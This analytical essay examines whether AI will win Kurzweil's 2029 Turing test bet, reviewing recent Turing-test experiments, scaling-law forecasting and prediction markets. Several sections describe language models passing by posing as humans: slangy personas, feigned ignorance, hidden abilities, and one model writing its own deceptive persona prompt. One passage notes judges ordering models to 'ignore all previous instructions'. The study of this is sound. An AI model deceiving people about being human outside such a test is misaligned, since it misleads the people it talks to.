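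People around the world wrote to congratulate Kurzweil on winning his bet. In *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2014) called the congratulations premature. He objected to Goostman's childish persona and argued that limiting conversations to five minutes made it very likely that a program would fool naive judges. In his own chat with Goostman, he asked how many marbles a bowl would hold if he added two to the two already there. It answered "Not too many" and said it had forgotten the exact number. It also complained three times that he hadn't told it where he lived, although he had told it before the last two complaints.

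Since 1990, Kurzweil had expected people to claim prematurely that a machine had passed the Turing test. He now quoted his 2005 book, in which he predicted that knowledgeable observers, "probably including myself", would debunk these claims. He also predicted there that machines would be able to pass long before most people agreed that one had passed.

### The San Diego experiments

The best-known tests of language models come from the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) used a two-party format, in which each judge talked to a single candidate for five minutes and then decided whether it was human. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules.

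A three-party test should be harder for the machine, because the judge can compare it directly with a person. In earlier three-party tests of older language models, judges identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that newer models did far better. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a longer experiment.

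The participants in the five-minute games were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the person being judged. The judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side, then said which was the person. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. Half the conversations had no more than eight messages, so a judge typically asked each candidate only about four questions.

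Some models received a persona prompt, which told them to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The others received only details of the game, some recent news, and an explanation that they were taking a Turing test and had to convince the judge they were human. The table shows how often judges chose each machine as the human.

| Machine | Persona prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
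|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | – | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate. Without it, the model was still told its task, but judges identified it as a machine in nearly two games out of three. The table is a poor guide to how the models compare, because GPT-4o played only without a persona. In the earlier two-party format, judges took GPT-4o for a human 77 per cent of the time when it had a persona.

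A commenter in a forum discussion, *Large language models pass the Turing test*, argued that a machine had now fulfilled Turing's forecast, a quarter of a century late. The results support this. Even without a persona, the two newer models met Turing's standard, which was that judges identify the machine no more than 70 per cent of the time. But ELIZA nearly met it too, since the Prolific judges identified it only 73 per cent of the time. Many judges who took ELIZA for the human said it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

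GPT-4.5's 73 per cent win rate is also a strange result for a test of whether people can tell a machine from a human, because a perfect imitation would win only half its games. Judges would have been right 73 per cent of the time if they had reversed every verdict, so they were noticing a real difference and drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so a machine only has to seem more human than most of them to succeed. They add that the human foils might have done equally well if somebody had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old. That may be true, but judges who practised and learned whether their guesses were right could stop falling for the persona.

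### How the judges decided

Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, although Turing's examples included arithmetic and chess. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the candidate's writing style or how smoothly the conversation went.

The most successful judges typed nonsense or told the candidate to ignore all its previous instructions, a common trick for making a language model abandon its role. Few judges tried this, and Jones and Bergen caution that those who did may simply have been more skilful. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective approaches, although Kapor had expected questions about experience to expose a machine. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily imitate people's accounts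 of being in love or feeling the wind on their faces because so many people have written about such things.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Jones and Bergen recruited 205 more people through Prolific and made every game last 15 minutes to find out whether more time would help the judges. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, and gave both language models the same persona as before. Judges chose GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of 150 games, LLaMa in 56 per cent of 151 and ELIZA in 17 per cent of 95.

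GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5, but the change of model makes their scores hard to compare. LLaMa's scores are easier to compare because the model, the persona and the source of volunteers stayed the same. Its score on Prolific fell from 65 to 56 per cent. That drop could be chance, but ELIZA's score also fell, from 27 to 17 per cent, as one would expect if extra time helps judges. Judges also did better against LLaMa in the five-minute games when the conversation lasted longer, but exchanging more messages made no difference in the 15-minute games. Extra time probably helped a little, but it didn't enable ordinary judges to identify either language model.

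### Why judges in New Zealand were almost always right

Temtsin and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch. Each of 37 judges questioned a person and GPT-4-Turbo for as long as they liked, and 36 identified the machine. The researchers also ran 37 games of Turing's original version, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and judges correctly told the two apart in only 16. Under the researchers' reading of Turing, a machine passes if judges do no better against it than against the man, so GPT-4-Turbo failed by a wide margin.

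The Christchurch researchers suggest that short time limits may explain why other models passed. Their judges took 14 minutes on average to identify the machine, and 24 minutes in the man-and-woman game. But they found no relationship between a game's length and whether the judge was right. Only four games ended within five minutes, and the judges were right in all of them. Judges presumably stopped early when the answer seemed obvious, so the lack of a relationship doesn't prove that time is unimportant. Still, judges in San Diego did no better than chance, even though their 15-minute games lasted slightly longer than the average Christchurch game against the machine.

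The model and its instructions seem a better explanation. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and the researchers chose it because it cost less than GPT-4. They prompted it to play a student at the university and write up to two sentences in "formal language", while also making frequent grammatical errors. This was very different from the slangy persona that worked in San Diego. Undergraduates there identified GPT-4o, with no persona, in 83 per cent of games, so a rate of 97 per cent for an older model with an awkward prompt isn't very surprising. Testing the same model and prompt under both procedures would settle the question, but nobody has done this.

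Temtsin and colleagues also controlled their participants more closely, putting the judge and the human foil in separate supervised rooms and excluding people who already knew each other. They object that online experimenters can't see what volunteers are doing. A distracted foil, or one who copied answers from a chatbot, would make the machine look more human by comparison. This worry is reasonable for the Prolific results, though GPT-4.5 also won most of its games against undergraduates. Under the rules Kurzweil published, deterring cheating is one of the main tasks of the bet's committee, so it would have to guard against the same problem.

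A smaller test that they describe gave a similar result. Judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten seven-minute games. The researcher behind that test concluded that ChatGPT-4 had a 0.98 per cent probability of passing, but that figure is the probability that judges who were guessing would be wrong exactly once in ten games.

### A test in Finnish

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in Finnish because it would have seen much less Finnish text in training and because everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. In May 2026 they ran 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2. Judges correctly identified the human in 17, were wrong in 16 and could not decide in three.

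The games were less like the bet than their length suggests. They had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but every participant acted as a judge and a foil at the same time, and judges asked only about five questions on average. The system also gave the model the length of the person's answer and instructed it to match, which removed one possible clue.

The judges relied heavily on language, which misled them. In 23 exchanges they cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They were right in two of these, wrong in 15 and undecided in the rest. In one exchange, the model advised its ten-year-old self not to worry about what others thought, in casual spelling with a missing comma. The human recommended exercising earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge took the model for the human because of its spelling and punctuation. Judges who looked for known weaknesses of language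 models did better, but judges tried this in only 14 per cent of exchanges.

The researchers counted the model as passing if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. This standard is easy to meet with so few games. With three games undecided, the judges would have had to be right 23 times and wrong only ten for the model to fail. The study also didn't include a weak program like ELIZA to check that its judges could recognise an obvious machine. The results are good evidence that using Finnish did not expose ChatGPT 5.2, but weaker evidence that Finns can't tell it from a person.

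How the researchers obtained the persona may matter more. They described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to write a suitable prompt. It produced instructions to use incomplete sentences, forget details and avoid "understanding everything too quickly and perfectly". In San Diego, models had succeeded only with a persona that researchers wrote. Bergen concluded, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that models could appear human but perhaps not work out how to do so. ChatGPT 5.2 apparently could work this out, at least when asked.

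Specialised experience is harder to fake. Segersven and Henttonen describe a 2025 test among rock climbers in which a model got the facts and slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This result fits Kapor's argument better than the San Diego results do. The climbers knew from experience what a convincing answer should contain, while most judges in a general test lack such expertise.

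### Friends, groups and voices

Other recent tests have changed who takes part or how they communicate. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to imitate one member of their team, using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues chatted for up to ten minutes with two candidates and had to say which was the person they knew. They chose the system in seven of ten games against a friend doing an impression, and the real person in 13 of 20 games against the system. Neither result differs reliably from chance.

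The players had to stick to a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper. The researchers discouraged personal questions because asking about last year's birthday present would have made the game trivial. The researchers also describe a separate study in which imitations of a person failed to fool people who knew that person but did far better with strangers. The bet requires judges who don't know the foils, so they lack the advantage of familiarity, although two hours of conversation would let them get to know each candidate a little.

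In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in groups, and each acted as both judge and candidate. The people sometimes mistook models for humans, and made enough unexpected mistakes that no single sign of being human seemed reliable. Spoken conversation still gives judges more evidence. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people classified recorded dialogues correctly 73 per cent of the time. Nine AI models given the same task averaged only 45 per cent, so the bet's ban on machine help might not disadvantage judges much.

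Nobody seems to have published a test with judges trained to expose language models. Temtsin and colleagues even excluded computer science and philosophy students, because Turing said in a 1952 radio discussion that the judges "should not be expert about machines".

### Low bar or fair test?

When the San Diego results first appeared, Marcus dismissed them much as he had dismissed Goostman. He wrote in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that fooling many people for a few minutes doesn't mean a machine could "fool a trained judge for hours". He credited the researcher Toby Ord with quickly pointing out that the paper was less convincing in its details. He also thought the persona showed that success still depended partly on tricks, and noted that ChatGPT without a persona had lost to ELIZA. That comparison is weak, since 21 and 23 per cent are too close to show that ELIZA did better.

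The 15-minute experiment partly addresses the complaint about short conversations, but 15 minutes is an eighth of the bet's two-hour interview. As for the lay judges, Jones and Bergen found that those who said they knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were no better at identifying them. This suggests that such differences among ordinary volunteers matter little, but it doesn't show how well specialists would do. Jones and Bergen propose testing experts, paying judges for correct answers and letting them practise.

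They also defend the persona, arguing that every program needs some instructions and that a model could be trained to behave this way without a prompt. They argue that superficial tricks can't be enough in a three-party test, because the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. But if judges decide mainly by style, as the Finnish judge did in preferring casual spelling to the Bitcoin advice, a machine can beat those people on style alone.

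The philosopher William Rapaport argues in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) that the question of whether language models have passed "the" Turing test has no answer, because there are only various tests that resemble Turing's. He borrows Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. A machine that convinces a credulous judge in a chat may not convince an incredulous one who knows its likely weaknesses. Rapaport would rather ask whether any system consistently passes many such tests with many judges. GPT-4.5 has begun to meet that standard by passing with two groups of volunteers, but nobody has yet shown that a machine can withstand aggressive probing.

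The complaint about lay judges is therefore weak as an argument about what Turing wanted, but much stronger as a criticism of the bet. Turing may have seen the difference between a mild standard and a demanding one. In 1950 he expected machines to succeed at the five-minute game within about 50 years, but in the same 1952 discussion, according to Temtsin and colleagues, he said it would take "at least 100 years" before a machine passed.

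Marcus's deeper objection is that even a fair pass would show only that people are gullible. He would prefer a test in which a machine watches an unfamiliar television programme and answers questions about it, and he offered to bet that no system of the time would come close to human performance. Jones and Bergen partly agree. They interpret the Turing test as a measure of how human a machine seems, and Bergen says that the successful models won by making mistakes like a person, not by displaying knowledge. One of the judges' most reliable reasons was that a candidate had not known something. Kurzweil, by contrast, still considered the test the right measure of human-level intelligence in 2014, provided it had the right rules.

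What a Turing test measures depends on what the judge asks. Small talk about the weekend tests whether a machine can seem human, and requires little reasoning. A judge who describes an unusual practical problem, waits for a plan and then changes one detail also tests whether the machine understands the situation. Turing's format allows both, but most judges in the San Diego tests stayed closer to small talk.

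### What the results imply for the bet

In the bet, each judge talks to one computer and three people and declares each of the four human or machine. Let q be the probability that a judge declares the computer human. If the judges decide independently, the probability that at least two of the three do so is

3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³

The first term is the probability that exactly two judges call the machine human, and the second is the probability that all three do. The total is 0.84 when q = 0.75 and 0.16 when q = 0.25, so a majority vote moves the probability of passing further from 0.5. The assumption that the judges decide independently favors a strong machine, because all three question the same machine and may find the same flaw. If they always agreed, the probability of passing would be q.

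GPT-4.5's 73 per cent is not a suitable value for q (it would give 0.82), because it measures how often judges picked the machine over one particular person as the human. A perfect imitation would score 50 per cent in that game. In the bet, a judge who can't tell the four candidates apart and accuses one at random will accuse the computer only a quarter of the time, so the same imitation would have a q of 0.75.

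Two-party results are closer to q because the judge in those tests also gives a verdict on each candidate. At GPT-4's rate of 54 per cent, a machine would have a 56 per cent chance of satisfying at least two of the three judges, and at GPT-4o's 77 per cent it would have an 87 per cent chance. But the judges in the two-party tests had only five minutes and had not met the three human rivals.

Because of the ranking condition, even a perfect imitation passes only 9 trials in 16. Ignoring ties, the computer has to come first or second out of four equally convincing candidates, which happens half the time. Ties improve its chances slightly because they count in its favour. The computer gets a median rank of 3 or 4 in half of all trials, and this is always enough to pass, since at most one foil can have a median of 4. In another 1 in 16 trials, it passes with a median of 2.

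We can therefore be confident that a machine will pass only if it seems more human than the people do, as GPT-4.5 did in short conversations. The 73 per cent figure is more useful here because a ranking is a series of comparisons.

The table converts such results into chances under the bet's rules. It assumes that each judge ranks the candidates by repeatedly picking the most human of those who remain, then identifies only the last-ranked candidate as the computer. It also assumes that the odds between the computer and any one human foil stay the same throughout the ranking.

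| How often judges prefer the machine to one person | Implied q | At least two judges call it human | It passes a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (GPT-4-Turbo, no time limit) | 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 50% (perfect imitation) | 0.75 | 84% | 56% |
| 59% (GPT-5, 15 minutes) | 0.84 | 93% | 72% |
| 73% (GPT-4.5, 5 minutes) | 0.94 | 99% | 90% |

These figures show how much a machine's chance of passing depends on the judges and on the machine's instructions. A machine that would almost certainly fail under the conditions in Christchurch would have a 90 per cent chance of passing under those in San Diego. The figures are not forecasts of the bet, because none of the judges had two hours or any special skill.

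### Two hours with a hostile judge

In the 15-minute games, a judge typically asked each candidate about 11 questions. At that pace, a two-hour interview allows about 88. Suppose each question has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the machine. It would then have a 90 per cent chance of going undetected through 11 questions, but only a 41 per cent chance through 88. With three such judges, the chance that at least two found nothing would be 37 per cent, so a machine could do very well in every published test and still be more likely than not to lose the bet.

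A hostile judge would also choose better questions. She could type nonsense, order the candidate to drop its role, or make an impossible request of the kind most models still failed to handle in 2026. She could ask about a childhood home in the first ten minutes and ask about it again an hour later. The Finnish judges compared answers in this way in only 5 per cent of exchanges and it did not help them, but they had only a few answers to compare.

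The test's length could also make the human foils less convincing. Each of them talks to three judges for two hours apiece, or six hours per trial. Tired people forget what they said, give short answers and lose interest, all of which a judge might mistake for signs of a machine. The computer doesn't tire, and its builders can give it written notes about its invented life.

A machine taking the test has to hide some of its abilities. In the San Diego tests, software delayed each reply based on the length of the message and the answer, because an instant paragraph would have given the machine away. Knowledge is harder to disguise than speed. Temtsin and colleagues report that the persona in the earlier two-party test described somebody who was "not very knowledgeable about stuff" and "pretty bad at math". If there are only four questions, a machine can keep up that persona by dodging most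 of them. A judge with two hours has time to explore what the supposed person knows. Someone who claims to have worked as a nurse, for example, should know about drug doses but probably not about medieval Portuguese law, and should be able to explain where she learned any surprising fact.

Too much ignorance would also look suspicious. Kurzweil recognized Goostman as a machine partly because it kept forgetting simple sums. The machine needs to show roughly the knowledge its character would have, and make the mistakes such a person would make. If it struggles with a multiplication early on, it shouldn't solve a harder one an hour later without a reason.

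## How well trends have predicted dates

The Turing tests held so far show how particular models did against particular judges, but not when a machine will pass a two-hour test with a hostile judge. To predict that date from a trend, a forecaster has to know how fast the trend is moving and how far it must go before a machine passes. Forecasters have predicted the speed fairly well, at least for computing power and loss, but have been much worse at predicting how far the trend must go.

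### Smooth curves and uneven ones

People who extended the curve of computing power got its general shape right, even though Kurzweil expected the doublings to come too quickly. Loss has also been predictable, and not only for GPT-3. OpenAI said that its methods for GPT-4 had "very predictable behavior across multiple scales", a remark that Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) quote in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

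Scores on particular tasks are less regular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing attempts to predict a large model's task scores from the loss of smaller ones in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. The scores closely followed a linear trend in only 39 per cent of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

Schaeffer and colleagues found where the regularity is lost by following each question from the model's raw probabilities to the final mark, using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, including HellaSwag and PIQA. A model first gives the right answer a probability among everything it could write. The scorer then compares only the listed options and marks the question right if the correct one has the highest probability. On one benchmark, the raw probability of the right answer rose steadily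 with training compute for about 90 per cent of the questions (a correlation above 0.75). That share fell to 40 per cent when only the listed options counted, and fell further when each answer was marked simply right or wrong.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 4 per cent and the most likely wrong answer 3 per cent, while a larger model gives them 8 and 9 per cent. The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability, but only the small model gets the question right. Schaeffer and colleagues think scaling laws for wrong answers might be possible. That would help with multiple-choice tests, but in a conversation the possible mistakes include anything a machine might write.

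Average performance across many tasks is easier to predict than performance on individual ones. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work by Gadre and others, who found clearer trends across dozens of benchmarks. Loss can also be a good guide to ability if the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a finding by Mayilvahanan and others that the two then correspond even when the model's size and design change. But laboratories don't keep the data the same, and they have added reinforcement learning. Averages are also a poor guide to the bet, because a judge trying to expose a machine will look for what it does worst.

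There is hardly any trend data for human-level conversation. The published Turing tests differ in length, format, judges and persona, so forecasters cannot fit a trend to the scores of GPT-4 (54 per cent), GPT-4.5 (73 per cent) and GPT-5 (59 per cent) and extend it to 2029.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave a reason to doubt that trends can predict when a machine will pass the Turing test. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and conclude that nobody can predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. If keeping up a human identity for two hours is an emergent ability, today's failures don't show how close a success is.

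Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made a fuller case for janus's point that a steady gain can look sudden under all-or-nothing scoring. Take a sum with a five-digit answer, and suppose that a model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. The probability of a fully correct answer is then the probability for one digit raised to the fifth power:

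| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

Each row improves on the one above by one digit. Researchers who count only perfect answers would see almost no progress and then a sudden jump, even though the number of wrong digits falls steadily. On a test of 100 questions, the first model would probably score zero.

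Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the scoring method caused these jumps, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on the GPT-3 family. The jumps disappeared when they counted wrong digits instead of marking each whole answer right or wrong. When they kept the strict scoring but added more test questions, even the smaller models did better than chance. Of the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, more than 92 per cent appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. The researchers also produced sudden "abilities" in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough score.

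Critics accept part of this. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, denies that the abilities had disappeared and points to tasks that still show jumps, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models throughout their training on two large sets of exam questions. The models' results began to improve only after the loss had fallen below a certain threshold, even with scores that gave credit for partial progress. In that case, a forecaster can use the loss only after a model has passed the threshold and its location is known. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that better scores remove some of the irregularity but not all of it.

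The dispute matters less for the bet than it might seem, because the judges give no credit for a nearly convincing machine. Even if every ability improves smoothly, the pass rate could rise quickly. A machine with a 3 per cent chance of exposure at each of about 88 questions would get through a two-hour interview 7 per cent of the time. If that chance fell to 0.3 per cent, it would get through 77 per cent of the time. The speed of this change would surprise anyone who had only watched machines fail. Measuring the exposure rate every few months could give warning of it, but nobody has published such measurements for hostile judges.

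### A threshold that AI has nearly reached

Forecasting itself offers a recent example. Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of AI programs competes with professional forecasters, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists how far the programs finished behind or ahead:

| Tournament | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
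| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

A line through the first four results would have shown the programs falling further behind, but about a year later they had almost caught up. Four points on a curve can therefore be a poor guide to the next two. The scores are noisy, so the programs may not have improved in one jump.

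It is also hard to say whether the programs have now reached the professional level. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI had probably reached parity with skilled people on the institute's own benchmark. A year earlier he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* concluded from Metaculus' results up to May that AI was approaching the site's ordinary users and was still far from its professionals. In Wilson's summer results, the difference between the teams was far too small to be statistically significant, yet four of the ten professionals beat every program. Forecasting tests have numerical scores and known outcomes, which Turing tests lack, but the date when programs match professionals still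 depends on the test.

### What a thousandfold error does to the date

Suppose a forecaster knows exactly how fast computing power is growing but misjudges how much a machine needs. If the true requirement is F times the estimate, and computing power doubles every T years, the date moves by

T × log₂(F) years

A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, so it moves the predicted date by ten years if each doubling takes one year, and by twenty if each takes two. The seven-month column below is based on the growth rate Epoch AI reported in January 2026 for the world's total AI computing capacity.

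| Error in the requirement | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 years | 3 years | 7 years |
| 1,000 times | 6 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 12 years | 20 years | 40 years |

Errors of this size are realistic. In the Direct Approach, the estimated compute needed for a two-hour interview varies by a factor of more than a billion, depending on how observant the judge is assumed to be.

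Turing forecast that a machine with 10⁹ binary digits of storage would meet his standard by about 2000. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the first models to do so, has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 6.5 × 10¹² digits at the usual 16 per parameter. That is 6,500 times his figure, or 12.7 doublings. At one doubling every two years, the increase would take 25 years, which is how late his forecast was. His error about storage is therefore the right size to explain the delay, but the match is partly a coincidence, since ordinary computers had passed 10⁹ digits well before 2000 and a smaller model might have met his standard too.

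The level of computing power that forecasters tie to an event is sometimes largely arbitrary. AI Impacts reconstructed how Kurzweil arrived at 2045 for the singularity. By his figures, the computers built each year would match the combined power of all human brains by the early 2030s and exceed it a billionfold by the mid-2040s. He chose the later point, though the same curve would have supported a date more than ten years earlier. AI Impacts thought a billionfold might make sense as an upper bound, but saw no reason why the disruption shouldn't come sooner.

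Uncertainty about the requirement greatly weakens a forecast that names a single year. Suppose the best estimate puts the pass at the end of 2029, but the requirement could be up to 1,000 times smaller or larger, with every number of doublings in that range equally likely. With one doubling a year, the pass could come in any year from 2020 to 2039, each with a 5 per cent chance. If no machine has passed by the end of 2026, thirteen of those years remain, including three up to the deadline, so Kurzweil's chance of winning would be 23 per cent. With one doubling every two years, it would be 13 per cent.

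Anyone who gives Kurzweil much better odds must therefore be relying on evidence besides the growth of computing power. The obvious candidate is how well language models already converse, which nobody could have observed in 2002.

### The record of dated forecasts

AI pioneers often gave dates that were much too early. Most of the forecasts below come from The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website.

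| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Expected by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1950 | A machine plays the five-minute game well | About 2000 | About 2025 |
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | 1958 | A computer is world chess champion | 1968 | 1997 |
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can | 1985 | Not by 1985 |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" probably exists | 2000 | Not by 2000 |
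| Marvin Minsky | 1970 | A machine has an average person's general intelligence | 1973–1978 | Not by 1978 |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Computers have humanlike abilities | About 2010 | Not by 2010 |

Turing's forecast was comparatively accurate. The event he predicted took 75 years instead of 50, 1.5 times as long as he expected, while the chess championship took almost four times as long as Simon and Newell expected. But he was forecasting something much easier to achieve than general intelligence, since even ELIZA came close to it in the San Diego study.

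The Archive's list can't be used to estimate how often such forecasts fail, because it sorts them only into "falsified" and "open", with no category for those that came true. It does show that even leaders in the field, such as Simon, Newell and Minsky, made forecasts that failed. Most of these failures are weak evidence about extrapolation. Moravec's is the exception, because he explicitly derived his 2010 date from the exponential growth of computers. Using much the same trend, he later expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, 40 years after his earlier date.

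Kurzweil claims that 86 per cent of his predictions come true, according to RIA Novosti's Russian news article *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026). Such a score depends heavily on who judges the predictions and how much lateness they allow. Five of his dated forecasts bear on the Turing test. Supercomputers reached his estimate of the brain's computing power two or three years late. The best-known disputed claim that a machine had passed the test came in 2014, a few years after the decade in which he expected such claims. Language models began learning from large amounts of text in the late 2010s, about when he thought computers would read on their own. But $1,000 worth of hardware fell short of his forecast by a factor of 150, and nobody has simulated a whole human brain. Three of the five forecasts count as correct if he is allowed five extra years, but only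 one does if he is held to his own dates.

A fairer test is to compare Kurzweil with other forecasters of the time. He recalls in the article that when he first gave the 2029 date in 1999, Stanford held a conference to discuss it, and the 1,000 people there thought it would take about 100 years. By his account, experts at a 2006 conference expected it to take about 50. If a machine passes near 2029, his forecast will have been much better than either group's. But both figures come from him, and people are more likely to remember experts they proved wrong than experts who agreed with them.

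Even if Kurzweil's 2029 prediction comes true, it will be weak evidence for his method. Suppose twenty people each pick a year between 2000 and 2060 at random. Each has about an 8 per cent chance of coming within two years of the right answer, but there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one of them will. That person's guess, and the theory behind it, would then become well known. Kurzweil's bet was already famous in 2002, long before anyone could know the outcome, so he was not singled out for being right. His success would be more impressive than that of an obscure forecaster discovered in 2030, but it would still be one success, and his detailed account of how it would happen has already failed.

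### What forecasters expect of the bet

In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance. Their median date for a machine passing a long, adversarial test had moved from 4 December 2028 in February 2025 to 10 May 2029 in October, according to Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* The expected wait therefore shrank by less than three months over a period of nearly eight months.

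Forecasts about AI in general have since moved the other way, toward earlier dates. Between June and late October 2026, the Metaculus median for the first "weakly general" AI system moved from June 2028 to September 2027, and the median for a fully general system moved from February 2033 to November 2030. These changes show how much a crowd's median can move in four months. They also suggest that the 2025 figures for the Turing test may now be too cautious, although neither question is about the bet.

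Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, are much less sure that Kurzweil will win. They put the chance that AI will pass the bet's test by the end of 2029 at 58 per cent in April 2025 (Manifold, *AGI When?*), 52 per cent that November (Manifold, *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing test?*) and 54 per cent in June 2026 (Manifold, *Markets by Daniel Reeves*). Their estimate barely changed over this period, although the models improved a great deal.

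In November 2025, a Manifold market with the same title as Barnett's Metaculus question stood at 55 per cent, 30 points below the Metaculus figure from a few weeks earlier. Part of the gap may come from how the sites work. In June 2026, a trader who thought the probability was 85 per cent could buy at 54 per cent and expect a gain of 57 per cent, but would have to wait until the end of 2029 to collect it. Few people will tie up even play money for that long, so a wrong price can last.

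Traders may also doubt that the test will take place. To win, Kurzweil needs a properly run session with a serious machine in it, and that machine has to pass:

P(Kurzweil wins) = P(a serious test takes place) × P(a machine passes, if it does)

If Metaculus' 85 per cent covered only the machine's ability, and Manifold's 54 per cent covered both that ability and whether a serious test is held, the implied chance of a serious test would be 64 per cent. Nobody knows whether the two groups divide the question this way, but at least one Manifold market explicitly depends on a particular test being held. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which stood at 60 per cent in July 2025, pays out on Kurzweil only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he won, so even a convincing pass in another Turing test would not count.

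Traders discussing *AGI When?* raised the same doubts. One thought that nobody had planned any tests and that the bet would most likely end with one of the bettors conceding. Another expected the Foundation to hold a test in 2029 but was certain that nobody would train an AI to lie well enough to pass it, so Kurzweil should lose under the literal terms of the bet. That trader was too certain, because LLaMa fooled most judges in San Diego for 15 minutes with only a persona prompt, and Meta published its parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can train it further. It is still unclear who would pay to build a machine that can lie consistently for two hours, when companies earn their money from models that tell the truth.

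Forecasting questions about the Turing test can also end without an answer. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) asked about a medal for a program that passes the test. Forecasters' median prediction was July 2031, but Metaculus closed the question in March 2025 and marked the result "Ambiguous".

*AGI When?* estimates the year in which an AI capable of passing a high-quality, adversarial Turing test will exist. Its headline estimate was 2031 in April 2025. By March 2026 it had moved to 2036, according to Manifold's own page, and by May to 2046. The estimate is a mean, so a small chance of a very late date can raise it by years. When it stood at 2031, one trader added up the probabilities and found a 62 per cent chance of a pass by 2029.

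Even so, the 2046 estimate is inconsistent with the market on the bet. If there is a 54 per cent chance of a pass by the end of 2029, and every other outcome counts as 2050, the mean can't be later than about 2039. The market behind the 2046 estimate does accept the bet's rules as one suitable test. But it runs only to mid-century, and if nobody ever demonstrates a pass, it would presumably resolve to one of the last years. Traders who expect no one to run the test therefore have a reason to buy those years, even if they think machines are already good enough to pass.
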